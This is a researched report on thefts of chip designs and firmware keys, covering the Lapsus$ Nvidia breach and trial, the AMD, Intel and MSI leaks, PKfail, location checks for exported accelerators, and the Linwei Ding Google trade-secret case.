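The group set Friday 4 March as the deadline for the hardware folder, but that day it released files from Samsung instead. On Saturday it told followers to "GIVE US TIME" and threatened to block anyone who asked about Nvidia. There seems to be no later report of the folder's release, so it probably never appeared in public. The folder may not have contained what the group said. HotHardware thought that the design files were very likely encrypted and of little use outside Nvidia's network, and SemiAnalysis also raised that possibility. The group may also have sold the folder or lost interest. Police arrests could explain why it did not appear in April, but not why the group missed its March deadline.

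### What the British trial settled

Police arrested Arion Kurtaj, a British teenager whom prosecutors described as a key player in Lapsus$, on 24 January 2022 and took his phones and laptops. The attack on Nvidia followed within weeks. Police arrested him again on 30 March and a third time in September, when, according to prosecutors, he was in the middle of attacking the games company Rockstar.

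Three psychiatrists agreed that Kurtaj had autism and ADHD, and the judge found him unfit to plead. The jury at Southwark Crown Court therefore had to decide only whether he had done the acts in the charges. In August 2023 it found unanimously that he had done all twelve. The jury must be sure to make such a finding, but it is not a conviction. A 17-year-old co-defendant stood an ordinary trial. LBC's *Jury finds teenager responsible for computer hacking spree* (2023) reports that the jury convicted him of one count each of fraud, blackmail and computer misuse, and acquitted him of hacking and blackmailing the telecoms company BT. His blackmail conviction must therefore concern Nvidia.

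In December 2023 Kurtaj received a hospital order with no end date and the 17-year-old an 18-month rehabilitation order, according to the City of London Police. Kurtaj appealed, arguing among other things that the jury should not have seen the anonymous chat messages in Nvidia's internal report on the attack, which the company's senior director for software product security had presented at the trial. The Court of Appeal agreed in *Arion Kurtaj v R* (2025) that some of the messages were hearsay but held that the trial judge could admit them. It found that she should have excluded Kurtaj's earlier hacking convictions, but dismissed the appeal because the rest of the case against him was very strong. It also named the co-defendant, Thalha Jubair, who was by then an adult. In 2026 another court sentenced Jubair to five and a half years in prison for a 2024 attack on London's transport authority,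 according to the CPS's *Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years each*.

The theft from Nvidia is therefore the best established, because it was proved in court, but the court did not confirm everything on the first list. The trial judge said the defence could not realistically dispute that the attacks had happened. The argument was over who had carried them out, so nobody had to establish how much data left Nvidia or what the hardware folder held. A threat to publish files can be blackmail even if the blackmailer is bluffing about some of them. After the sentencing, The Star's *Teen who leaked 'Grand Theft Auto VI' as part of Lapsus$ gang* (2023) put the haul at "as much as one terabyte", but that is the group's own figure, and the appeal judges did not give one.

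Lapsus$ had said that it was not working for a government, and the jury held two British teenagers responsible for the attack. But prosecutors said that unknown associates had helped them, and nobody has shown publicly where all the copies went.

### A predicted national security disaster

SemiAnalysis called the theft a disaster for Nvidia, other chip companies and the national security of Western governments. The two parts of its argument depend on different files.

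The first concerns the files that Lapsus$ had already published. Nvidia brings out a new generation about every two years, so the configuration files described products that it would still be selling in 2024. SemiAnalysis thought the simulators and tests exposed a critical part of Nvidia's design process, because they showed how Nvidia weighs one design choice against another. Although anyone could download the files, SemiAnalysis expected Western competitors to leave them alone for legal and ethical reasons and some Chinese firms to use them, which would let Chinese GPU designers "catch up massively".

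SemiAnalysis argued that complete Verilog from the hardware folder would let hostile firms study Nvidia's logic directly, and that they might even rework the designs for the 14-nanometre process of the Chinese foundry SMIC. It said that the data "could have been sold" to a government and that the breach might prove to be the most significant case of corporate espionage in a generation.

The second part mainly assumed that the folder would be released, which did not happen, although a private sale would have the same effect. Even then, a buyer would have had to redo the physical design for SMIC's process, so the files would only have been a starting point.

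The first part is stronger because the files were real, but it does not distinguish files that lost their value quickly from files that did not. Nvidia presented Hopper later in March 2022 and published a long technical description of it, so within weeks a rival could lawfully read much of what the configuration files had revealed. The two AI libraries are evidently Nvidia's versions of Torch and Caffe, frameworks that anyone could already download. The simulators would have stayed useful for longer, since a company does not publish the designs it rejected. They would have been most useful to a team that already understood GPU architecture well, which would have had to separate general lessons from details specific to Nvidia. The driver source is somewhere in between, because it contains years of work on scheduling and avoiding faults, but much of it controls hardware that a rival does not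 have.

### What became of the published files

The harm that researchers have documented came from the two code-signing certificates. Such a certificate identifies the holder of a signing key, and the keys for these two leaked with them, so anyone could sign software in Nvidia's name. By 5 March 2022 people had uploaded samples of software signed with them to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. *Malware now using stolen NVIDIA code signing certificates* (Dissent, 2022) cites a report by the security journalist Lawrence Abrams that the samples included Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows, and Cobalt Strike, a commercial intrusion tool that criminals often misuse.

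Nvidia's leaked certificates had expired. Windows normally rejects drivers signed with expired certificates, but Microsoft had made an exception for certificates dated before 29 July 2015 so that old hardware would keep working, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. A malicious driver with Nvidia's old signature could therefore still load, and drivers have wide powers over the computer. This was a real danger to Windows users, but it had nothing to do with designing chips and was not the harm that SemiAnalysis had predicted.

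There appears to be no publicly documented case of a rival using the Nvidia code. No known lawsuit, company admission or published chip analysis has traced any of it to a competitor's product, and nobody seems to have published a systematic search for such use.

The lack of evidence is weak support for the view that nobody used the code. A competitor that studied Nvidia's simulator and then wrote its own would leave no copied lines for an investigator to match. Most firms ship drivers only in compiled form, so Nvidia would need a court order to compare source code, and a Chinese court would be very unlikely to grant one against a nationally favoured chip designer. To examine an accelerator made for Chinese customers, an outsider would first have to obtain one. If a government bought the hardware folder, both buyer and seller would have strong reasons to keep the sale secret.

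The lack of public evidence that any Chinese firm used the files is only weak evidence that none did. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst in March 2022 put the chance of such use at 50 percent and expected public evidence to emerge in one such case in five. After nearly five years without any, the analyst should lower the estimate to about 44 percent. If evidence would emerge in half of such cases, the estimate should fall to 33 percent. The estimate therefore depends on how likely anyone was to notice, and detection was probably unlikely.

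Progress at Chinese GPU firms would not show whether they used the leaked files either. Moore Threads, for example, was founded in 2020 by the former head of Nvidia's business in China. Firms like it can hire experienced engineers, buy Nvidia's products, read its manuals and build on open-source software, so one would expect Chinese chips to improve with or without the leak. Better evidence would be a competitor's driver that reproduces an obscure Nvidia mistake or contains an internal Nvidia name, or testimony from an engineer who saw the files in use.

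Open-source driver developers could not safely use the Nvidia source code that Lapsus$ leaked, although the group claimed to be helping them. Developers built Nouveau, a community Linux driver for Nvidia chips, largely by studying how the hardware responds to commands. They need to be able to show that their code is their own work. If someone reads Nvidia's leaked source and then writes similar code, Nvidia can cite both the access and the resemblance to support a copyright claim. Widespread publication can end trade secret protection, but copyright in the code survives it. Developers on such projects therefore have good reason to avoid leaked files altogether. ReactOS, a free replacement for Windows, had to audit its code after a 2006 allegation that part of it was improperly derived from Windows.

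In May 2022, ten weeks after the open-source demand, Nvidia published the source code for part of its Linux driver, the modules that run inside the operating system's core. There is no evidence that the blackmail prompted the release, and preparing one usually takes much longer than ten weeks. Nvidia kept the rest of the driver and its firmware closed and published nothing comparable for Windows. The release gave open-source developers code they could use safely. It also made the stolen copy less valuable, because anyone, including a Chinese firm, could now read that part of the driver lawfully.

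### AMD's graphics files, 2020

SemiAnalysis compared the Nvidia folder that hackers had threatened to leak with an earlier theft from AMD. On 25 March 2020 AMD disclosed that someone had stolen graphics files from it and posted some of them online.

The thief told TorrentFreak, in an interview republished by HackerNoon, that in November 2019 she had found unencrypted "hardware source codes" for AMD graphics chips on a hacked computer. She said the files covered three designs. Coberly's *Source code for AMD's upcoming graphics products has been swiped* identifies these as the then-current generation (Navi 10), the next one (Navi 21) and the chip for Microsoft's forthcoming Xbox Series X (Arden). She valued the files at $100 million and said she would leak everything if she found no buyer.

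She published some of the files on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a project called "AMD-navi-GPU-HARDWARE-SOURCE". AMD sent GitHub a takedown notice saying that the material was "stolen from AMD" and existed nowhere else, then had to report at least four more copies on the site. Takedown notices help verify a leak because the company has to give the exact location of the files and claim them as its own, while press statements are usually much vaguer. The day after AMD's disclosure, the thief opened a second project with what she called proof and again asked for bids, according to Alcorn (2020), in *AMD's Big Navi and Xbox Series X GPU 'Arden' Source Code Stolen*.

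Reports disagreed about what the published files were. TechPowerUp's *AMD Reports Theft of Graphics IP, Stolen Information Not Core to Competitiveness* (2020) describes them as mostly driver or firmware code. Pirzada's *Here's The Deal About AMD's Stolen GPU IP* cites several people with long experience of Verilog who had looked at the files on GitHub. They said the files were partial Verilog for isolated functions, written around AMD's internal design conventions and therefore close to useless to anyone else. They said nobody could build a chip from them, though there was a very slim chance of finding a security flaw in those functions. They judged from the thief's screenshots that the unpublished files were similar. Their opinion is better evidence of the files' value than the thief's price, but they were anonymous and had not seen the unpublished files.

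AMD confirmed the theft of "test files related to a subset of our current and future graphics products". It acknowledged that the thief had more files than she had posted, and said that the stolen material was not core to its competitiveness or security. AMD's description fits what Pirzada's sources saw. AMD also said that someone with the files had contacted it in December 2019, but the thief said that she had never spoken to AMD because she feared a lawsuit. One of them may have been wrong, or a second person may have had the files.

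The claim was therefore partly true. AMD confirmed that real hardware code had leaked, but the only evidence that the thief had the complete source of three graphics chips was the thief's own claim. In 2022 SemiAnalysis still described the stolen Navi 21 files as incomplete and "gibberish". There is no sign that any competitor used them, but we would not expect to see much sign if one had, for the same reasons as with the Nvidia code. The small amount of usable code is a better reason to think the theft did little damage.

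### Intel's partner documents, 2020

On 6 August 2020 Till Kottmann, a Swiss software engineer now known as maia arson crimew, published about 20 gigabytes of Intel files under the name "Intel exconfidential Lake". Kottmann said the files came from an anonymous source who had broken into Intel earlier that year, and that more would follow, according to AnandTech's *Intel Suffers Apparent Data Breach, 20GB of IP and Documents Leaked*.

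Kottmann posted the Intel files at once and without asking for payment, so the list of their contents is unusually good. CyberScoop found that the set consisted mostly of training manuals and technical documents for software and firmware development kits, though one section was labelled "Intel Restricted Secret". SiliconANGLE's *Intel investigating data breach following online release of 20GB of internal data* (2020) reports that researchers who examined the files for ZDNet judged them authentic. Kottmann's contents list also included sample code, circuit schematics, test versions of the BIOS and marketing templates. It mentioned "some Verilog stuff" for Intel's Xeon server processors, with a note that Kottmann was unsure what this was. Verilog is source code for hardware, but describing the whole set as leaked Xeon source code would be misleading.

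Intel said the files appeared to come from its Resource and Design Center, a site for customers, partners and other outsiders with accounts. It denied a hack and said it believed someone with access had downloaded and shared them. Winant's *Intel investigating breach after 20GB of internal documents leak online* reproduces ZDNet's account of a chat in which Kottmann's source claimed to have found the files on an unsecured server run by Akamai, a company that delivers web content for others. Both versions could describe the same documents, since a company may store partner files in more than one place. They imply different failures at Intel, which could trace a misused account but would have to close an open server.

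American prosecutors later charged Kottmann with conspiracy, wire fraud and identity theft. They alleged that Kottmann and others had hacked dozens of companies and government bodies since 2019, often by copying source-code repositories, and had posted data from more than 100. The indictment did not name the victim companies, according to the news report *Swiss hacker indicted after claiming credit for breaching Nissan, Intel*. The indictment therefore does not show how the Intel files got out.

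Intel confirmed the leak, but many of its partners could already read much of this material under non-disclosure agreements, so a state chip programme could have obtained some of it from any co-operative company with an account. The documents would have been more useful to a firm making computers around Intel's processors than to one designing a rival processor. The most sensitive-sounding item was a development kit for Boot Guard, the Intel feature that checks a computer's BIOS before it starts, but the kit was in an encrypted archive. BIOS source code and real boot keys for Intel-based computers leaked from other sources in 2022 and 2023, and they threatened computers already in use more directly than anything Kottmann published.

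## Judging the danger to chips in use when firmware or keys leak

Leaked firmware or signing keys can endanger machines already in use, whereas stolen RTL mainly helps someone design a chip. The damage from such a leak depends largely on whether the maker can still change which firmware and keys those machines accept.

### How a computer checks its firmware

Firmware starts before the operating system and any antivirus software, so malicious firmware is hard to detect and can survive a complete reinstallation of all the software that runs on top of it. Makers guard against it by signing their code with a secret signing key, also called the private key. Only someone who holds that key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check a signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character of the code has changed.

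The computer also needs a way to tell that it has the right public key. Designs vary, but signed start-up usually works like this:

1. In the factory, the maker burns a fingerprint of its public key into tiny fuses on a chip. The fingerprint is a hash of the key, and nobody can restore a fuse after burning it.
2. When the power comes on, the chip runs a small program that its designer built into the silicon. The program reads the public key stored with the first piece of firmware, computes its fingerprint and compares the result with the fuses.
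3. If they match, the program uses the public key to check the signature on that firmware, and starts the firmware only if the signature is valid.
4. The first piece of firmware checks the second, the second checks the third, and so on up to the operating system.

Engineers call the sequence a chain of trust and the part fixed in hardware its root. A failure near the root is the most serious, because code that starts early can interfere with every later check.

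Computers with Intel processors can use two features to check the code that runs at startup. Boot Guard checks the BIOS against a key fingerprint that the computer's manufacturer burnt into the hardware. Secure Boot, part of the modern BIOS standard UEFI, then uses lists of approved and forbidden signatures to check the software that loads the operating system. A "platform key" controls changes to those lists, and the computer keeps both the lists and the public half of that key in rewritable memory. An AI server has a host processor, a management controller and several accelerators, each with its own firmware to check.

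### Source code, debugging material and keys

Leaked source code makes programming mistakes easier to find. The maker can fix each one with a firmware update, as it would a mistake found any other way. But firmware teams reuse old code, so a leak can help attackers through several generations of products.

Documentation and debugging material helps an outsider understand the device. It may describe test functions and internal settings that the public manuals leave out, or include the tools that factory engineers use. If the maker locked the test functions before sale, this material does not give anyone control of a device, though it may save an attacker months of study. The maker can sometimes close a test function with an update, but a function built into the silicon stays until the next revision of the chip.

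An attacker with a private signing key does not need to find a mistake to exploit, because the chip will accept any code signed with that key as the maker's. If the matching public key is in rewritable memory, the maker can send out an update that replaces it. Microsoft can similarly set Windows to reject a stolen software certificate, such as those that leaked from Nvidia in 2022. If the key's fingerprint is in fuses and the chip has no spare, the maker cannot replace the key. A chip that rejected the leaked key would also reject the maker's own firmware and never start.

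Some designs let the maker replace a leaked key. A chip may hold fingerprints of several keys, so that the maker can cancel one by burning another fuse and sign with the next. Or the fused fingerprint may belong to a rarely used master key, which only authorises a second key for everyday signing. The maker can then replace the everyday key if it leaks, as long as the master key is safe.

An attacker with a leaked key must still get forged firmware onto a computer, which takes administrator rights, physical possession or a place in the supply chain. For most owners, the main danger is that an intruder who has already broken in could use the forged firmware to stay hidden for a long time.

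### Intel's Alder Lake code, 2022

In October 2022 someone posted about 6 gigabytes of BIOS code for Alder Lake, Intel's 12th generation of Core processors, on 4chan and GitHub. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Confirms Alder Lake BIOS Source Code Leak, New Details Emerge* describes the leaked files as including tools and code for building and optimising BIOS images. Slides from UEFI DevCon (2025), a conference for firmware developers, trace the leak to LC/FC, a manufacturer of Lenovo computers. The slides list leaked code from Intel, Lenovo and the BIOS supplier Insyde, along with debugging tools and several private keys.

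Intel confirmed that its code had leaked, apparently through a third party. It said it expected no new vulnerabilities because "we do not rely on obfuscation of information as a security measure", and invited researchers to report flaws for a reward. That is a reasonable answer about source code, which should be safe for outsiders to read if it is well written, but it does not address the keys, which are useful only while they are secret. Tech Newsday's *Intel confirms leak in Alder Lake BIOS source code* (2022) reports that the researcher Mark Ermolov found private keys for Boot Guard in the files. The firmware security company Binarly (2023) also found a private key that Intel seems to use for the firmware of its sensor hub, a small controller for a computer's motion and light sensors.

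The number of affected products is unclear because the reports give a processor generation but don't list the computers that use it. A Boot Guard key in the archive matters only if a manufacturer burnt that key's fingerprint into machines it sold. Intel's bug bounty could lead to ordinary updates for flaws in the code, but it would not help the owner of such a machine.

### MSI's keys, 2023

The breach at MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops, exposed keys for named products. According to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*, the extortion group Money Message claimed in March 2023 to have taken 1.5 terabytes of source code, private keys, firmware and databases, and demanded $4 million. MSI confirmed a cyberattack to the Taiwan Stock Exchange, and the group then began publishing the files.

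Alex Matrosov, Binarly's founder, announced in May that the leaked files included firmware image signing keys for 57 MSI products and Boot Guard keys for 116. Binarly's account two months later gives 166 products for the Boot Guard keys, which may be a fuller count or a typing error. Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* quotes Matrosov's warning that Boot Guard might not be effective on certain devices with Intel's 11th, 12th and 13th generation processors.

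MSI could sign new firmware with a new key, but boards whose owners never update would still accept the old one. It could not change the Boot Guard fingerprint fused into boards it had already sold. If the leaked key matches that fingerprint, the weakness will last until the owner discards the board. Security experts therefore expected a long period of weaker firmware security, according to Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years*. Intel was still investigating at the time.

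Matrosov also said that the leak affected "the entire ecosystem", which is harder to assess. Computer manufacturers normally generate their own Boot Guard keys, so a leak at one company should not affect another's products unless they share a key. Supermicro, which builds many AI servers, told PC Gamer that, based on its review so far, its products were not affected (*Intel Boot Guard private keys have reportedly leaked*).

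### PKfail, 2024

PKfail began with a platform key that American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies BIOS code that many computer makers adapt, generated for testing. According to Binarly's *PKfail*, AMI probably included the key in its sample code, assuming that customers would replace it. Many did not, and they sold computers whose Secure Boot depended on a key that AMI had given to numerous companies. In 2022 someone accidentally published one such key on GitHub.

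Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) disclosed the problem that July, after the company had searched tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade. It found 22 untrusted keys in almost 900 device models, and more than 10 percent of the images contained one, according to Candid.Technology. The oldest affected image dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024. Binarly then opened a free checking service, and 791 of the more than 10,000 images uploaded, or about 8 percent, had the fault, according to TechSpot. People who suspected a problem were probably more likely to upload their firmware, though. The affected products included servers, medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. The key from GitHub was the most common.

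This fault affected far more products than the MSI leak but is much easier to repair, because the platform key is in rewritable memory. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, advises owners to install the maker's latest firmware. It also points them to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the test key. Binarly (2024) praised Protectli, a company missing from its original list, for identifying and fixing the problem quickly. Owners still have to fix each machine individually, and a cash machine from 2013 may no longer get updates.

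### Servers and their management controllers

A management controller stays on when the rest of the server is off, and can reinstall the server's software remotely. An intruder who controls many of them could control a whole data centre. In June 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in AMI's management-controller software to its list of flaws that attackers had already used. The flaw was a programming mistake unrelated to any leak, but it shows that attackers will use mistakes in this kind of code, and leaked source code would help them find more.

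INC Ransom's unconfirmed claim of December 2026 includes this kind of firmware, but the group's published description does not appear to mention signing keys. If the group has none, the server makers could issue updates to fix any flaws the files exposed. If a later release included private keys, the makers would need to find out quickly which company had issued them, whether machines on sale used them, and whether the keys' fingerprints were stored in fuses.

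Keys can also leak without a break-in. In 2025 researchers found that the laptop maker Clevo had left private Boot Guard keys in its firmware update packages, where any customer could have downloaded them. Those keys protected laptops, but a server maker could make the same mistake.

### Why export controls need firmware that a rival cannot replace

Some American lawmakers want exported accelerators to report their location, and some policy experts want limits on what chips can do abroad. Nvidia's 2021 mining limiter was a commercial version of such a limit. Any such control that runs in firmware works only while the chip runs the maker's firmware.

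One way to check an accelerator's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. The server sends a random number, which the accelerator signs with its own key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 2 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the accelerator is within 200 kilometres. An accelerator in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A fast reply is good evidence that the accelerator is nearby, provided that the reply came from that accelerator and nobody has copied its key or changed its firmware, but a slow reply proves little because ordinary network delay could have caused it.

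Leaked keys matter more here than in ordinary computer security. A hospital wants its server's firmware to be genuine and will install an update that cancels a leaked key. Someone who has smuggled an accelerator into China has the hardware in hand, may want to replace the firmware, and has good reason to ignore the update. Cancelling the key through an update works well for PKfail but would not work against a smuggler. If the signing key for an accelerator's firmware leaked, the government would have to treat location reports from every chip that still accepted that key as unreliable, and send inspectors instead.

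Nvidia's current product for this purpose, Fleet Intelligence, runs mostly outside the chip. The customer installs server software that sends data about the accelerators to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says the software also collects measurements of each accelerator's firmware and configuration, signed with a certificate on the device that links back to an Nvidia root key. A second service compares these measurements with reference values made when Nvidia built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The software's source code is public, so a leak of it would do no harm, but a leak of the signing keys could.

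The integrity check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20, but cannot verify its integrity. The research group C4ADS traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving through Southeast Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. They were A100s, H100s and AD102-series chips, none of which supports the check.

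When Nvidia's monitoring software appeared in December 2025, Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that operators could decline to use it, so it was unlikely to stop smuggling. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software, Fleet Intelligence, for neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI computing power) outside the United States. Nvidia also said the software covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company would keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The requirement makes refusal harder for companies that buy openly from Nvidia, but it does not reach a buyer who gets chips through a shell company and never installs the software.

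### The American location proposals

The main proposal, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), has become less demanding since its sponsors introduced it in May 2025. The original bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in the chips it covered. A July draft from the House Rules Committee also accepted on-site audits and certified inventories, which do not depend on firmware. An August version, also published by the House Rules Committee (2025), allowed a year instead of 180 days and applied before export.

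The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That version did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and it counted some existing business practices as security mechanisms, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By November the Senate had put the Act and two other export-control bills into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

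On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to keep the three bills in the final text. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Because of the "or", the department could accept inventory monitoring alone. A company might then comply with software like Fleet Intelligence and regular counts, and a firmware leak would do less damage to the scheme. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. As of 4 December Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, which it has passed every year for half a century, and the White House could still seek changes.

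### China's questions about the H20

Within months, Beijing cited the American proposals against Nvidia. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an accelerator made for the Chinese market. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) reports that the regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. The regulator also claimed that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit documents, but gave no technical evidence in its statement. Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc* reports that an account linked to Chinese state television later repeated the claim about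 remote shutdown.

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, from August 2025, Nvidia says that its chips contain none of the three and never should. It argues that a built-in shutdown switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could take over, and cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. The argument is strong against remote shutdown, because anyone who stole the shutdown key could turn off accelerators in hospitals and traffic systems. It is weaker against location reports, because a thief who took those over would learn or falsify a chip's location. Nvidia's firmware signing keys are already a single point of failure of this kind, whether or not its chips have a shutdown switch.

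The denial concerns hidden features in the chips, so it does not rule out software that estimates a chip's location with the customer's knowledge. Nvidia released such software four months later, and Jacobs reports that it cannot disable a GPU.

The regulator does not appear to have published a finding, so the claim about the H20 remains unconfirmed. Beijing also had a commercial reason to make it, because it wants Chinese firms to buy domestic accelerators. By May 2026 it had blocked sales of both the H20 and the H200, according to Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*, which draws on the Financial Times. Chinese buyers still have difficulty finding out what the firmware can do. Nvidia keeps most of the source code secret, so they have to rely on its assurances or laboriously study the compiled code. They also can't replace Nvidia's code with their own, because signed firmware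 blocks changes by a chip's owner as well as by a thief.

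## Tracing stolen chip designs to employees, hackers and intermediaries

After design files are stolen, investigators have to find out who moved them, who received them and whether a government was involved. An employee is usually the easiest thief to identify, because the company issued the laptop, password and door badge he used. Hackers leave traces that may point to a group working in one country's interest, but rarely to a named person. An intermediary, such as a cloud company that deals closely with a chip designer, may never have touched a confidential file, so investigators look at its ownership, shipments and personal contacts. In all three cases, the link to a government is usually the weakest part of the case.

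### Linwei Ding and Google's AI supercomputers

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, is a Chinese software engineer who came to the United States in 2010 and started work at Google in May 2019. He wrote software that helped GPUs run efficiently in the data centres where Google trains its AI models. Google gave him access to confidential files about the chips, the software that manages them and the models for this job. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the indictment that opened the case, describes how he copied text from such files into the Notes application on his work MacBook, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded these to a personal Google Cloud account. Google logged certain transfers out of its network, but its software probably had little basis for connecting a new PDF with the original document.

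The indictment sets out his movements as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding starts uploading Google files to his personal account |
| June 2022 | Rongshu, a young Chinese company writing software to speed up machine learning on GPUs, offers him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month |
| 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 | Ding stays in China and, from December, meets investors on Rongshu's behalf |
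| 2 May 2023 | The first series of uploads ends |
| 30 May 2023 | Ding, by now founder and chief executive of Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, applies for a place in the Chinese start-up programme MiraclePlus |
| 24 November 2023 | He pitches Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more Google files, to a second personal account |
| 14 December 2023 | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January |
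| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |

Google noticed the uploads Ding made on 2 December, more than eighteen months after his first ones. Ding told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had destroyed every copy he had of Google's information. Google did not yet know about the earlier files or the two Chinese companies. On 29 December it learned of his pitch in Beijing, locked his laptop, checked his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

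Security cameras had filmed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the door of his building while he was in China, which made it look as if he was at the office. The FBI searched his cloud accounts on 13 January 2024 and found the files still in the first one, although he had sworn he had no copies. A document he had sent to a Zhisuan chat group suggested why he had taken the files. It said the company had experience of Google's ten-thousand-card computing platform and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it".

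Published counts of the files differ because the case grew and because the counts measure different things. The 2024 indictment alleged more than 500 unique files. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, which announced wider charges in February 2025, put the number at more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's final total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* mentions only "more than two thousand pages", apparently those containing the trade secrets in the charges.

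Those secrets fell into seven categories, covering the architecture of Google's TPUs and GPU systems, the software through which the chips communicate, the software that spreads work across thousands of them, and the SmartNIC, a network card Google designed for its AI supercomputers. Prosecutors named the fourth and sixth versions of the TPU in the first indictment, and Google did not unveil a sixth-generation TPU until May 2024, a year after the main uploads ended. RTL, netlists and layouts do not appear in any of the charges. Ding had specifications that would help a team plan a similar supercomputer, but no files from which a foundry could make the chips.

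### What economic espionage requires

American law treats theft of trade secrets and economic espionage as separate offences. For theft, under section 1832 of the federal criminal code, prosecutors must prove that the defendant took a trade secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. For economic espionage, under section 1831, they must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a "foreign instrumentality", which can include a company that a foreign government substantially owns or controls. The maximum prison sentence is ten years for each count of theft and fifteen for each count of economic espionage.

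Ding faced seven counts of each, one pair for every category of secret. Before the trial he argued that section 1831 could not apply, because no government had sponsored the theft and he had never passed the secrets to one. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments, holding that the law requires intent or knowledge rather than sponsorship or disclosure, and that the benefit may be strategic or reputational as well as economic. He also warned the prosecutors that someone can use an opportunity a government offers without meaning to benefit that government, and called the idea that Ding meant to benefit China's government rather than himself "dubious".

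At the trial in January 2026, the government relied on Ding's presentations to investors, which cited China's national AI policies, and on his application in late 2023 to a state talent programme in Shanghai, which pays people to bring skills to China. In the application he wrote that he would help the country reach the international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also showed that he planned to help two state-controlled entities build an AI supercomputer and develop their own machine-learning chips. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, said there was no evidence that Ding meant to use the documents. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), Fondo told the jury that Ding had supposedly spent months planning things and then never did them. On 29 January the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts.

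The espionage convictions failed because the charged theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence about Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned to work with such bodies from the start, and that his December 2023 download of the stolen files to his own computer was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

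On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage. His order, which MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes, also shows that a better-timed charge might not have been enough. He found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it. By late 2023 the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government". It can be hard for outsiders to distinguish selling to a state from spying for it, particularly where public bodies buy much of the computing equipment.

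The theft convictions stood. In June Chhabria had called the evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan "overwhelming", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge thought the usual range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the theft was. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 and a fine that Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts at $2,500.

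In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions do not require a jury verdict, so they do not restore the finding that Chhabria overturned. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. For now, the theft has been proved in court but the intention to help the Chinese government has not. Neither offence requires proof that anyone used the files, and there is no public evidence that Zhisuan built the supercomputer Ding promised investors.

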